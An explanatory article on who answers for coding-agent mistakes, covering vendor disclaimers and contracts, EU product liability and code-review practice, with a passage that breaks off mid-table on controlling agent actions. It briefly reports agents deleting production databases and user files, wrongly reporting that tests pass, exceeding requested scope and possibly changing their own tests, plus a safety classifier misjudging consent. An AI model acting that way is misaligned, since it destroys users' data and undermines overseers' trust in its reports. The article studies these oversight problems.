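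Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the auto mode classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when the model knew too little about the surrounding system. It recommended isolated environments but gave no error rate. The engineering post gave the rate as 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. A user who knows this can give more precise instructions. The post also advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

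Together, the two posts meet all four conditions, but a developer who installs Claude Code without reading Anthropic's website won't see either. Published rates also go out of date. The 17% is for a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. Companies also need to test a warning before they depend on it. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cautions that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users.

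### Candour, or a substitute for repairs?

A disclaimer can be an honest admission that a product has limits or an easy alternative to improving the product, and users read disclaimers both ways. Kim and colleagues asked participants why the search engine had expressed doubt. Of the 186 who had seen it do so, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question, five thought it was encouraging them to check, and a few suspected it was protecting its credibility or avoiding blame. *The Transparency Trap* suggests that users may also take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more because of it.

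Whether a warning is an adequate substitute for a fix depends on whether the vendor could have made the fix. Anthropic tried to reduce the classifier's misses by rewriting its instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Publishing the miss rate is therefore candid and useful, because customers can use it to decide which work to keep out of auto mode. Replit, however, could separate its development and production databases, and did so after the deletion. No warning about mistakes would have been an adequate substitute for that separation.

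Vendors can also add or drop a disclaimer without changing anything else. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 57.2% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to medical questions, but in only 2.1% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The newer model may have been more accurate, but probably not by enough to make caution almost unnecessary. Whether an answer has a disclaimer is therefore a poor guide to how risky it is.

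A vendor can warn users about a problem and also work to reduce it. OpenAI launched Codex in a sandbox and told users to review its code, so it did not leave safety entirely to them. It could not guarantee that the code was correct, and left users to check that. Such a warning may also protect the vendor if a customer later seeks compensation for faulty work, though how much depends on the contract and the law.

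## Do disclaimers shift responsibility from the vendor to the user?

Vendors put warnings on the screen and in their contracts, but the contracts have far more effect on who pays for a mistake. These contracts make the customer responsible for checking the agent's work and limit what the customer can claim if a faulty result gets through. Such terms are usually enforceable between a vendor and an American business. They protect the vendor less against consumers, especially in Europe, and they do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as the guests of a hotel with faulty booking software.

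### What the customer agrees to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to judge, before using an output, whether it suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is", with no promise about their quality. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes customers "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs.

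The contract for Cursor deals more directly with agents that act. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Business customers still sign Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*. A customer who turns on automatic execution, which runs the agent's code without confirmation, assumes all the risks, including outages and data loss. The customer must also arrange suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring.

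OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar clause for "dots and related agentic features". It makes users responsible for these agents' actions and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, dates the clause to 30 September 2026. The clause does not mention Codex, so it is unclear whether Codex counts as a related feature.

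Preview labels matter more in these contracts than as warnings. OpenAI and Anysphere both accept no liability for beta services, a category that includes previews and early-access products. For finished products, both promise businesses that the service will work largely as its documentation describes. A customer might have a claim if the documentation describes a mode in which the agent waits for approval and the agent doesn't wait. The promise would not help with a wrong date comparison, because no documentation guarantees that the agent's code will be correct.

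### How much a customer could recover

All three vendors also cap their liability, which limits the total they would pay if a claim succeeded. The caps below are for individuals and come from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the United States, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anysphere's *Terms of Service*.

| Vendor | Cap for businesses | Cap for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees from the past 12 months | Payments from the past six months, or $100 if greater |
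| OpenAI | Fees from the past 12 months | Payments from the past 12 months, or $100 if greater |
| Anysphere | Fees from the past 12 months | Payments from the past six months, or $100 if greater |

Suppose the hotel pays $100 a month for a business plan, and the agent's faulty repair costs it $30,000 in refunds and lost bookings. Any of the three vendors would cap its liability at $1,200. The hotel might recover less, because the contracts generally exclude lost profits, and those of Anthropic and Anysphere also exclude lost data. OpenAI and Anysphere lift the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's business terms have no such exception, although they apply only as far as the law permits.

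The vendors do make one larger promise to businesses, an indemnity for intellectual property. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. If another company sued the hotel because the agent had copied that company's code, the vendor would defend the hotel and pay any damages, without the usual cap. The indemnity covers only claims that the service or its output infringes someone's rights. It does not cover bad work, such as code that double-books a room or a command that deletes the guest records.

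Even for copyright, the indemnity has gaps that matter for software, because developers modify almost all generated code and combine it with other technology. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's changes or from such combinations. OpenAI's exclusion is wider. Read literally, its indemnity does not apply at all to output that anyone has modified or used with products from elsewhere.

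### The same agent under different terms

The subscription plan can determine which contract applies. For Claude Code, Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to the Team and Enterprise plans and to use through the API.

An American freelancer on a Max plan therefore has a worse contract than a company on an Enterprise plan. The consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions", which include software manipulation and system interactions. They exclude Anthropic's liability even for direct damage, as far as the law allows. The freelancer also indemnifies Anthropic against claims arising from use of the service. If a guest sued Anthropic over a booking system that the freelancer had repaired, the freelancer might have to pay Anthropic's legal costs. A business customer gives a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about its own inputs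 and prohibited uses.

British consumers get a better contract than American ones. The UK and American versions of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both took effect on 8 October 2025. In the UK version, Anthropic accepts responsibility for foreseeable loss caused by its negligence or breach of contract, normally up to six months' payments or £100, whichever is greater. It also acknowledges that paying subscribers have a right to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, and the cap does not limit rights that the law protects. The software is the same in both countries, so the difference comes from the law. However, the British terms forbid business use, so they give a freelancer little help with paid work.

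### What "as is" achieves in American law

American sales law adds certain promises to a contract even if the seller never makes them. One is the implied warranty of merchantability, a merchant's promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. It comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose rules on the sale of goods every state except Louisiana has adopted. A seller can usually exclude this warranty by writing "as is" or by using the word "merchantability" in a conspicuous clause, which is why the vendors' terms contain long passages in capital letters. Anthropic tells consumers that it uses capitals "to make sure that you see it".

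A seller cannot so easily disclaim promises it has made. If a specific statement about a product forms part of the bargain, the code treats it as an express warranty, and a general disclaimer has no effect to the extent that it cannot reasonably be reconciled with that warranty. "Runs your tests before every commit" could be such a statement, while "The best engineer you'll ever hire" is probably just sales talk. Business contracts often add that the written agreement replaces everything said earlier, which makes it harder to rely on statements from a sales call or launch post.

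The code also lets sellers exclude indirect losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so one-sided that a court refuses to enforce it. Courts rarely find an exclusion unconscionable when both parties are businesses and the loss is purely commercial. Some states limit disclaimers in sales to consumers. How far the code covers coding agents is unsettled, because it governs goods and many agents are online services. Where it does not apply, courts use ordinary contract law, which generally allows similar exclusions.

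Deliberate wrongdoing is harder to disclaim. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Californian law governs Anthropic's business contracts outside Europe and OpenAI's terms for American individuals, so the ruling would help those customers if the vendor deliberately harmed them. It would not help a customer whose agent wrote a bad fix, because businesses can still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract.

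### Fine print and advertising

Disclaimers protect vendors less under advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* warns that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. Advertisers also need evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

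The FTC has applied these rules to AI products. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC finalised its order in 2025. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said it was only 53% accurate in tests on general text.

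A vendor that advertised an agent as able to work unsupervised could therefore not rely on a clause telling customers to check everything. A clause can explain a claim, for example by stating which tasks a success rate covers, but it can't reverse the claim's main message. Vague slogans are harder to judge, because one buyer might take "AI software engineer" to mean human-level reliability while another takes it to mean a type of product. The FTC would have to show what reasonable buyers understood.

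Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act. They often can under state consumer laws, but the vendors' contracts make claims expensive to pursue. Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's terms for individuals send most disputes to private arbitration instead of court and forbid class actions, in which many customers sue together. Anysphere also forbids class actions and requires business customers to bring claims in Texas courts. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover a few hundred dollars, so a clause that a court might reject can still protect a vendor.

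### Europe's new product liability rules

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 will remove part of the vendors' contractual protection. It replaces the 1985 product liability law and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Its rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The rules may still cover an agent released earlier if its maker later changes it substantially through an update. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, depending on how much it changes the product.

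Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and reasonably foreseeable use includes mistakes such as those caused by a lack of concentration. A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract.

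However, the directive covers few of the losses that coding agents usually cause. Only natural persons can claim, so the hotel's company could not. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and destroyed or corrupted data they do not use for professional purposes. Financial loss alone, such as a missed sale, does not create liability. If an agent deleted a hobbyist's family photographs, the directive could cover the cost of recovering them. It would not cover the hotel's booking records, PocketOS's customer data, or a freelancer's work files, even if he also used them privately. According to the preamble, a person who can restore the data free of charge has not necessarily suffered a material loss.

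A manufacturer can also pay less, or nothing, if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A court might consider that a user had turned off permission prompts or ignored a specific warning. The court weighs such conduct against the defect instead of treating the contract as having already settled who is responsible.

The directive may increase the responsibility of some agent users. A business that sells software under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if an agent wrote the code. If a small company uses an agent to write a heating-control app and a fault in the app burns down a customer's house, the customer can claim compensation from the company. The company's contract with the agent vendor may prevent it from recovering that money from the vendor. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

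Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, and would have to ask the court to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Contracts and other national law still govern business losses. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission announced its withdrawal in 2025.

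### Who should answer for the damage?

The law determines who pays for a loss, but not who deserves blame. There is a good argument for holding users responsible, because they decide which agent to run, on which task and with what access, and the vendor cannot know that a certain folder contains the only copy of someone's work. Users also benefit from the agent's work, as when a freelancer finishes a job in an hour and still charges the client for it. Professionals are already responsible for work they do with their tools, so an engineer can't blame the spreadsheet when a bridge design is wrong. If vendors paid for every loss, they would raise prices, so careful customers would subsidise careless ones, and users would have less reason to keep backups.

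A spreadsheet gives the same answer every time, and its user can check how it got there. A coding agent's behaviour varies, and the vendor, which can study millions of sessions, knows much more about how it fails than a developer who sees only her own. The vendor also chooses the default settings and the advertising, and earns more when customers hand over more work. It can spread losses that would ruin one customer across all of them. If one user in 10,000 lost $50,000 of data each year, full compensation would cost $5 per user a year. Customers did not negotiate the terms that leave them with the loss, and most have probably never read them.

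In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should normally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Replit could separate development from production databases for all its customers at once, so that failure was mainly Replit's responsibility. Only Craig could put a copy of his project on another machine. In the PocketOS dispute, the founder and his cloud provider blamed each other. More than one party could have prevented that loss, so Calabresi's test supports sharing it.

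This approach fits the known accidents better than a rule that always blames the same party. By this standard, a blanket disclaimer is flawed because it puts the loss on the customer even when the vendor could have prevented it with a small change. But the approach is hard to apply because someone has to establish what each party could have done, and the vendor holds much of the evidence.

### The human nearest the failure

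In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

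One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room indicator showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was closed and made the accident worse. Many early accounts blamed them, even though they had acted on misleading information from a system that other people had designed. A developer who merges faulty code because the agent wrongly reports that all tests pass is in a similar position, except that she can usually run the tests herself.

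Elish's argument applies best where the contract assigns users control that they don't have in practice. Anthropic's own test showed that people approve nearly all dangerous commands after many permission prompts, so the company can't reasonably treat a click as proof of informed consent. The argument does not excuse a person who gives an agent a production password and turns off all the safeguards, because that person has made real decisions.

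### When is a duty to review realistic?

A person can fairly be blamed for missing an error only if they had a real chance to catch it. The work must reach them before it does harm, they must understand it and have time to examine it, and they must be free to reject it. The hotel's developer meets all these conditions when she reads a change of a few characters to code she knows. If her manager expects her to approve 60 long diffs a day, she no longer has the time, and much of the responsibility moves to the manager.

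A vibe coder who can't read code doesn't meet them, though he can still make a backup or pay a programmer to review the code. A product sold to people like him should therefore depend on limits and recovery tools that work without code review. Selling to non-programmers and then relying on them to review the code would be hard to defend morally, even where the contract is valid.

Actions that take effect at once, such as the deletion of Craig's files, need a different duty from a general instruction to review output. Anysphere's clause on automatic execution is more realistic for these actions because it calls for safeguards that the customer can set up beforehand. OpenAI's standard of appropriate oversight can fit many situations, but a customer can't tell from it how much oversight is enough, and after an accident it is easy to say that there should have been more.

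### Open-source projects name a human

When contributors submit code that an agent wrote, several open-source projects hold a named person responsible for it. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guide lets only humans add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must review all the generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. The guide also provides an "Assisted-by" line for naming the AI tool.

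Fedora, a Linux distribution, adopted a similar rule in 2025 that makes the contributor the accountable author. LLVM, a project that builds programming tools, requires contributors to read and review generated material before asking anyone else to. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, instead banned AI-written contributions in 2024, and QEMU, which makes software for running virtual machines, did the same in 2025. Both acted partly out of concern about copyright.

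Like a vendor's disclaimer, these rules place no responsibility on the toolmaker, but their requirements are more realistic. Contributors choose when to submit and can take as long as they need, and the code reaches no users until a maintainer accepts it. The rules also protect volunteers who get no benefit from the agent and would otherwise have to find its mistakes.

The named contributor's accountability is rarely financial, since most open-source licences also supply the software "as is" and contributors don't normally promise to compensate users for bugs. Contributors are expected to fix problems and explain their code, and they risk losing the project's trust. LLVM expects them to be able to answer questions about their work during review, so someone who submits working code but can't explain it hasn't met the standard.

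## How should people review the code an agent writes?

Rules such as the Linux kernel's require a named person to review an agent's code and answer for it, but they don't specify how to do the review. It is sensible to make the easiest corrections first. The reviewer agrees on a plan with the agent, then checks the finished change against the request, looks for edits the request didn't call for, reads the diff, traces the code paths where a fault would do the most harm, and makes sure that someone can explain and maintain the result.

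### One short diff, step by step

Suppose the hotel's developer wants to let guests cancel their bookings online up to 48 hours before arrival. She asks the agent for a plan, and it proposes deleting cancelled bookings from the database. The hotel's accountant needs those records, so the developer tells the agent to mark the bookings as cancelled instead. If she had noticed the problem only in the finished code, she would have had to read a second diff with the correction.

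The agent then writes this function. It runs when a logged-in guest opens a cancellation link, which contains the number of the booking.

```diff
+def cancel_online(guest, booking_id):
+    booking = find_booking(booking_id)
+    if hours_until(booking.arrival) < 48:
+        return "Too late to cancel online. Please call us."
+    booking.status = "cancelled"
+    save(booking)
+    email(guest, "We have cancelled your booking.")
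```

The agent has also added a test in which a guest cancels a booking a week ahead, and it passes.

She now compares the code with her request, phrase by phrase. The code lets guests cancel online and enforces the 48-hour limit, but it never checks that the booking is the guest's, as "their own" requires. This is easy to miss because the code emails the guest about "your booking", which suggests that ownership has already been checked.

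Next she looks at the list of changed files. She expects to see the booking code, the page with the link and the test. If the agent has also edited the login settings, she asks it to undo that edit or submit it separately with a reason.

Reading the diff line by line may not reveal the fault, because a line is missing and the lines that are there all do what they appear to do. The project may already have a function that returns a booking only to its owner, but the diff wouldn't include it. Reviewers in Farrag's study sometimes had to point out existing code of this kind.

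She traces a risky path by picking a value that an outsider controls and following it through the code. The booking number comes from the link, so a guest can change 1041 to 1042. The function then finds booking 1042, cancels it and emails the person who changed the number. The guest who made booking 1042 is not told and arrives to find no room. The fix is to add a condition that refuses the request if the booking belongs to someone else, and a test in which one guest tries to cancel another's booking.

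Finally, she checks that she or a colleague can explain the code without asking the agent, including why each condition is there. Reviewers now meet more authors who can't do this, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Of the survey respondents asked about changes since AI-assisted coding began, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said less often.

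A reviewer who finds a fault should formally request changes instead of approving with a condition. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial start-up who approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". The review platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the team merged them without meeting the precondition.

### Small changes and dangerous places

A small change is easier to review because the reviewer has fewer interactions between edits to consider. Five edits form 10 pairs that might interact, while 50 form 1,225. Most pairs are harmless, but the reviewer has to know the code well to tell which ones are. Of the difficulties that Newman and colleagues asked about, oversized changes were the most common. Among respondents, 47% said they came up in at least half of reviews, and 60% said they had become more frequent since AI-assisted coding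 began.

Anthropic's AI code reviewer raised an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 0.5 on those with fewer than 50, according to company figures reported by InfoQ (2026). It found more issues per line in the small pull requests, perhaps because large changes contain more repetitive, harmless code or because the tool misses more in them. Splitting a large change gives the reviewer fewer faults to find at once, though it doesn't remove any.

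Splitting also has drawbacks. Each part needs its own description and approval, and a part that makes no sense without the others is harder to judge than the whole. A useful first split is between tidying and changes in behaviour, so the reviewer knows which diff should not change the program's results.

Some code deserves close reading even when the change is tiny, because a fault may cause serious harm before anyone notices it in ordinary use.

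| Area | Why a fault can escape notice or do lasting damage | What to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and access | Honest users always get the right result | Whose data each request can reach |
| Payments | Faults may appear only when a request repeats or fails halfway | What happens if the same payment arrives twice |
| Data migration (converting stored records to a new format) | Restoring the old code does not restore the old records | What happens to incomplete records, and how to get back |
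| Infrastructure (servers, networks and their permissions) | One changed setting can affect every program that depends on it | Which systems the setting opens, closes or deletes |

Practitioners already single out security code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. One writer warned that authentication code "looks correct" to anyone who isn't deliberately thinking like an attacker. Others wanted people to write all security code themselves and a lead engineer to review it.

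### What 203 developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers about how they supervise coding agents. Over five weeks in August and September 2026, they recruited adults who used agents, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. They then used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to reach developers outside North America. Participants could receive $6. The researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had spent under 13 minutes on a questionnaire designed to take 20 to 30. The remaining 203 respondents lived in 25 countries, though 64% were in the United States. Half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

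Sixty-nine percent of respondents said line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. More than half found large changes difficult to review, and 51% struggled to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

About half of the developers (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Wu and colleagues also asked all respondents how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often did so for at least one type, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who inspected diffs were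 less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

Developers who knew about the dangers were no more careful than those who didn't. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The first share was 1.6 times as high, while the odds (the number who did so divided by the number who didn't) were 3.02 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 6.38. The odds ratio fell to 2.76 when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey.

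The survey doesn't show that learning about incidents makes developers careless. It took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether the knowledge or the carelessness came first, and something it didn't measure, such as a heavy workload, may explain both. All the answers are self-reported, so developers who say they review code carefully may not. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be reasonable. The sample was not random, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

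Most respondents (83%) said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), followed by keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and dealing with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Those who found permission prompts and other interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand.

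Developers interrupted an agent mainly because it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Asking for a plan and checking the scope of the changes address these problems directly. Only 34% interrupted because of a risky command. Differences between people explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while the kind of work explained only 2%. Wu and colleagues therefore advise teams to agree on rules for agents' permissions instead of leaving them to individual habit.

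### Must someone read every line?

If people can't review every line as fast as agents write it, a team can slow the agents down or let some code through unread. Newman and colleagues describe organizations at both extremes. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and the Linux distribution Debian require a person to review every pull request. The software company StrongDM tells its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

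People who want to read all the code an agent writes argue that reading is the only way to find faults that no automatic check can catch, and that nobody can take responsibility for code they haven't read. They also distrust substitutes for reading, such as tests. Wang and colleagues point out that tests are no longer independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code.

Their opponents reply that skimming 2,000 lines protects users less than closely reading the 100 lines that handle money. They would rather have people focus on plans and specifications, read code selectively, and let AI reviewers check the rest. The history of compilers partly supports them. After the FORTRAN compiler began translating programs into machine code in the 1950s, programmers gradually stopped checking the translation and came to rely on test suites and proofs. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written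 Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) recounts this history but notes that a compiler translates precise instructions, while an agent has to guess what an incomplete request means and may change its own tests.

The cancellation function partly supports both sides. Someone could read every line and still not notice that it never checks whether the booking belongs to the guest cancelling it. A tester could find the flaw without reading any code by logging in as one guest and trying to cancel another's booking, but only if they thought to try it.

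### A platform its operator could not read

Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman who could not review the code by reading it. She had no formal training in software engineering, but she used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and was responsible for running it. They interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and checked her account against six months of project records where they could.

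She approved or revised each plan before the agent began. The finished change then went through tests, and a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed it. She tried the result on a private staging copy, and nothing reached production without her approval. The agents had no access to production data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question and compared their answers.

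Staging worked well for checking visible behavior, such as whether a page did what she wanted, but the serious failures were in functions she couldn't see. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if eight of ten checks had passed and the other two had never run. In the worst incident, a monitor classified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

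The case shows that someone can run a working product without reading its code, but also that the checks that replace reading are software too, and their faults can stay hidden for the same reasons. The researchers found that her checks covered 69 of 84 items from four public security standards, which doesn't prove that the platform was secure. This is one operator's experience, and nobody measured how many faults a trained reviewer would have found in the code.

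### How closely people read agents' pull requests

A rule that someone must read everything protects users only if people follow it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Its figures imply that a person took part in reviewing only 16% of them. But in projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, people helped to review about 30% of both kinds, so the lack of human review isn't specific to agents' work. People's comments differed more, with about a quarter of those on agents' pull requests being commands to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human-written ones.

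The developer who gave an agent a task may read the code before submitting it, so a pull request with no recorded review may still have been read. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40% of agents' pull requests, this developer was the only person who had examined the code. In their sample, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written code, which stayed at about 14%. The researchers warn that such comparisons can reverse depending on whether the developer who gave the task counts as a reviewer. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from people, which could mean that reviewers read them more closely or that the changes were harder to understand.

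By contrast, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that human review declined at a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had tripled from its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in open-source AI research projects, where reviewers wrote fewer comments per line even on code with no sign of AI use.

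The company's results are the best evidence for reading less of the code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The missing check in the cancellation function, for example, wouldn't show up in them until somebody exploited it and the hotel found the cause.

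### How much do AI reviewers catch?

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a proposed change and comments on it or gives a verdict. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its own AI reviewer. People still decide whether to approve each change. InfoQ reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. These figures show that the comments are usually sound, but they don't measure how many faults the tool misses.

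To measure how many defects a reviewer catches, researchers need changes with known faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect into an open-source project. The best AI reviewers it tested found about a third of these defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. The models tested were from the GPT-5.2 generation or similar, so newer ones may do better.

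In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three current Claude models on 90 patches that agents wrote for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong, and most of those failed a stricter set of tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. No combination of model and setting accepted fewer than 45% of the wrong patches.

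If 17% of incoming patches are wrong, roughly the researchers' estimate for Django, about 9% of the patches accepted by Opus at high effort would still be wrong. That is good value at 12 cents a review, but people would still need to check the code. The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may have checked for something the original problem report didn't require. Opus also seemed to remember many of the official fixes from its training, so its results may differ on a company's private code. Shen and Zhang work on a tool that uses AI reviewers in this way, which makes their finding that none of the settings reliably stops wrong patches more credible.

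*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. It attributes the gap to noisy comments from AI reviewers. But maintainers may also leave a pull request to the AI because they have no interest in merging it, so the comparison is weak evidence of the quality of the reviews.

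AI reviewers haven't yet made it easier for the people who use them to keep up with reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said AI had improved their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI. A person who starts from an AI's findings may also miss what the AI missed. *Who Approved This?* raises this concern about an engineer who used an agent to review agents' work and then verified its findings.

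The evidence weighs against banning human review, because AI reviewers miss too many faults and other automatic checks can fail unnoticed. It also weighs against treating human approval as proof that someone read the code. Under a workable rule, people read every line in the dangerous areas, and elsewhere they check the plan, scope and results and read a selection of the code. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and keeping track of the code that nobody has read. Otherwise, reviewers will skim whichever diffs arrive when they are tired.

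### How reliance on agents affects later reviews

People can read code selectively only if they know the program well enough to choose what to read, and working with an agent can weaken that knowledge. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a website for playing a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their code. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then took an unannounced quiz of 12 questions about their own code, without looking at it.

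Students who used the agent built a more accurate game in less time but scored much lower on the quiz. They then had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. They started from better code but did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Among agent users, those who accepted edits automatically or pasted the task description into the prompt tended to understand less. These habits may not have caused the difference, since students who already understood less may have relied on them more.

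The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now old, but a better model wouldn't necessarily help, because the students struggled to understand code they hadn't written. The experiment is less informative about professionals, who may work on the same program for years and have colleagues to ask.

Code review has traditionally helped fill such gaps, because reviewers learn how the program works and authors learn from the reviewers' comments. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents said reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. Respondents were split on whether reviews had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase. One interviewee was reluctant to let his reviewing agent run by itself because reviews were his main way of following what was happening in the product.

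Agarwal and colleagues suggest that there may be a cycle in which overloaded reviewers read less closely and so understand less of the code, which makes the next review harder. They base this theory on what practitioners write, and nobody has yet tested the whole cycle. The cancellation function shows how it could happen. To find the fault, the developer had to know that the booking number came from a link that any guest could edit. If an agent had also written that part of the website, and nobody had read it, she would have had less reason to look.

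## What should an agent be allowed to do without asking?

A developer can review a code change after the agent writes it, but she has to review a dangerous action before the agent takes it. An agent may take hundreds of actions on a single task, most of them harmless, and nobody can think carefully about each one. So she has to pick out the few that need her attention and make sure that a mistake among the others can't do much damage.

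### Four ways to control actions

Suppose the hotel's agent is about to run a script that removes old test bookings. The developer can answer a permission prompt or let the script run in a sandbox. She can also set standing rules for which commands the program will run, refuse or send to her for approval. With automated approval, a second model approves or rejects the command in her place.

| Arrangement | What it can stop | What it can miss | Main cost |
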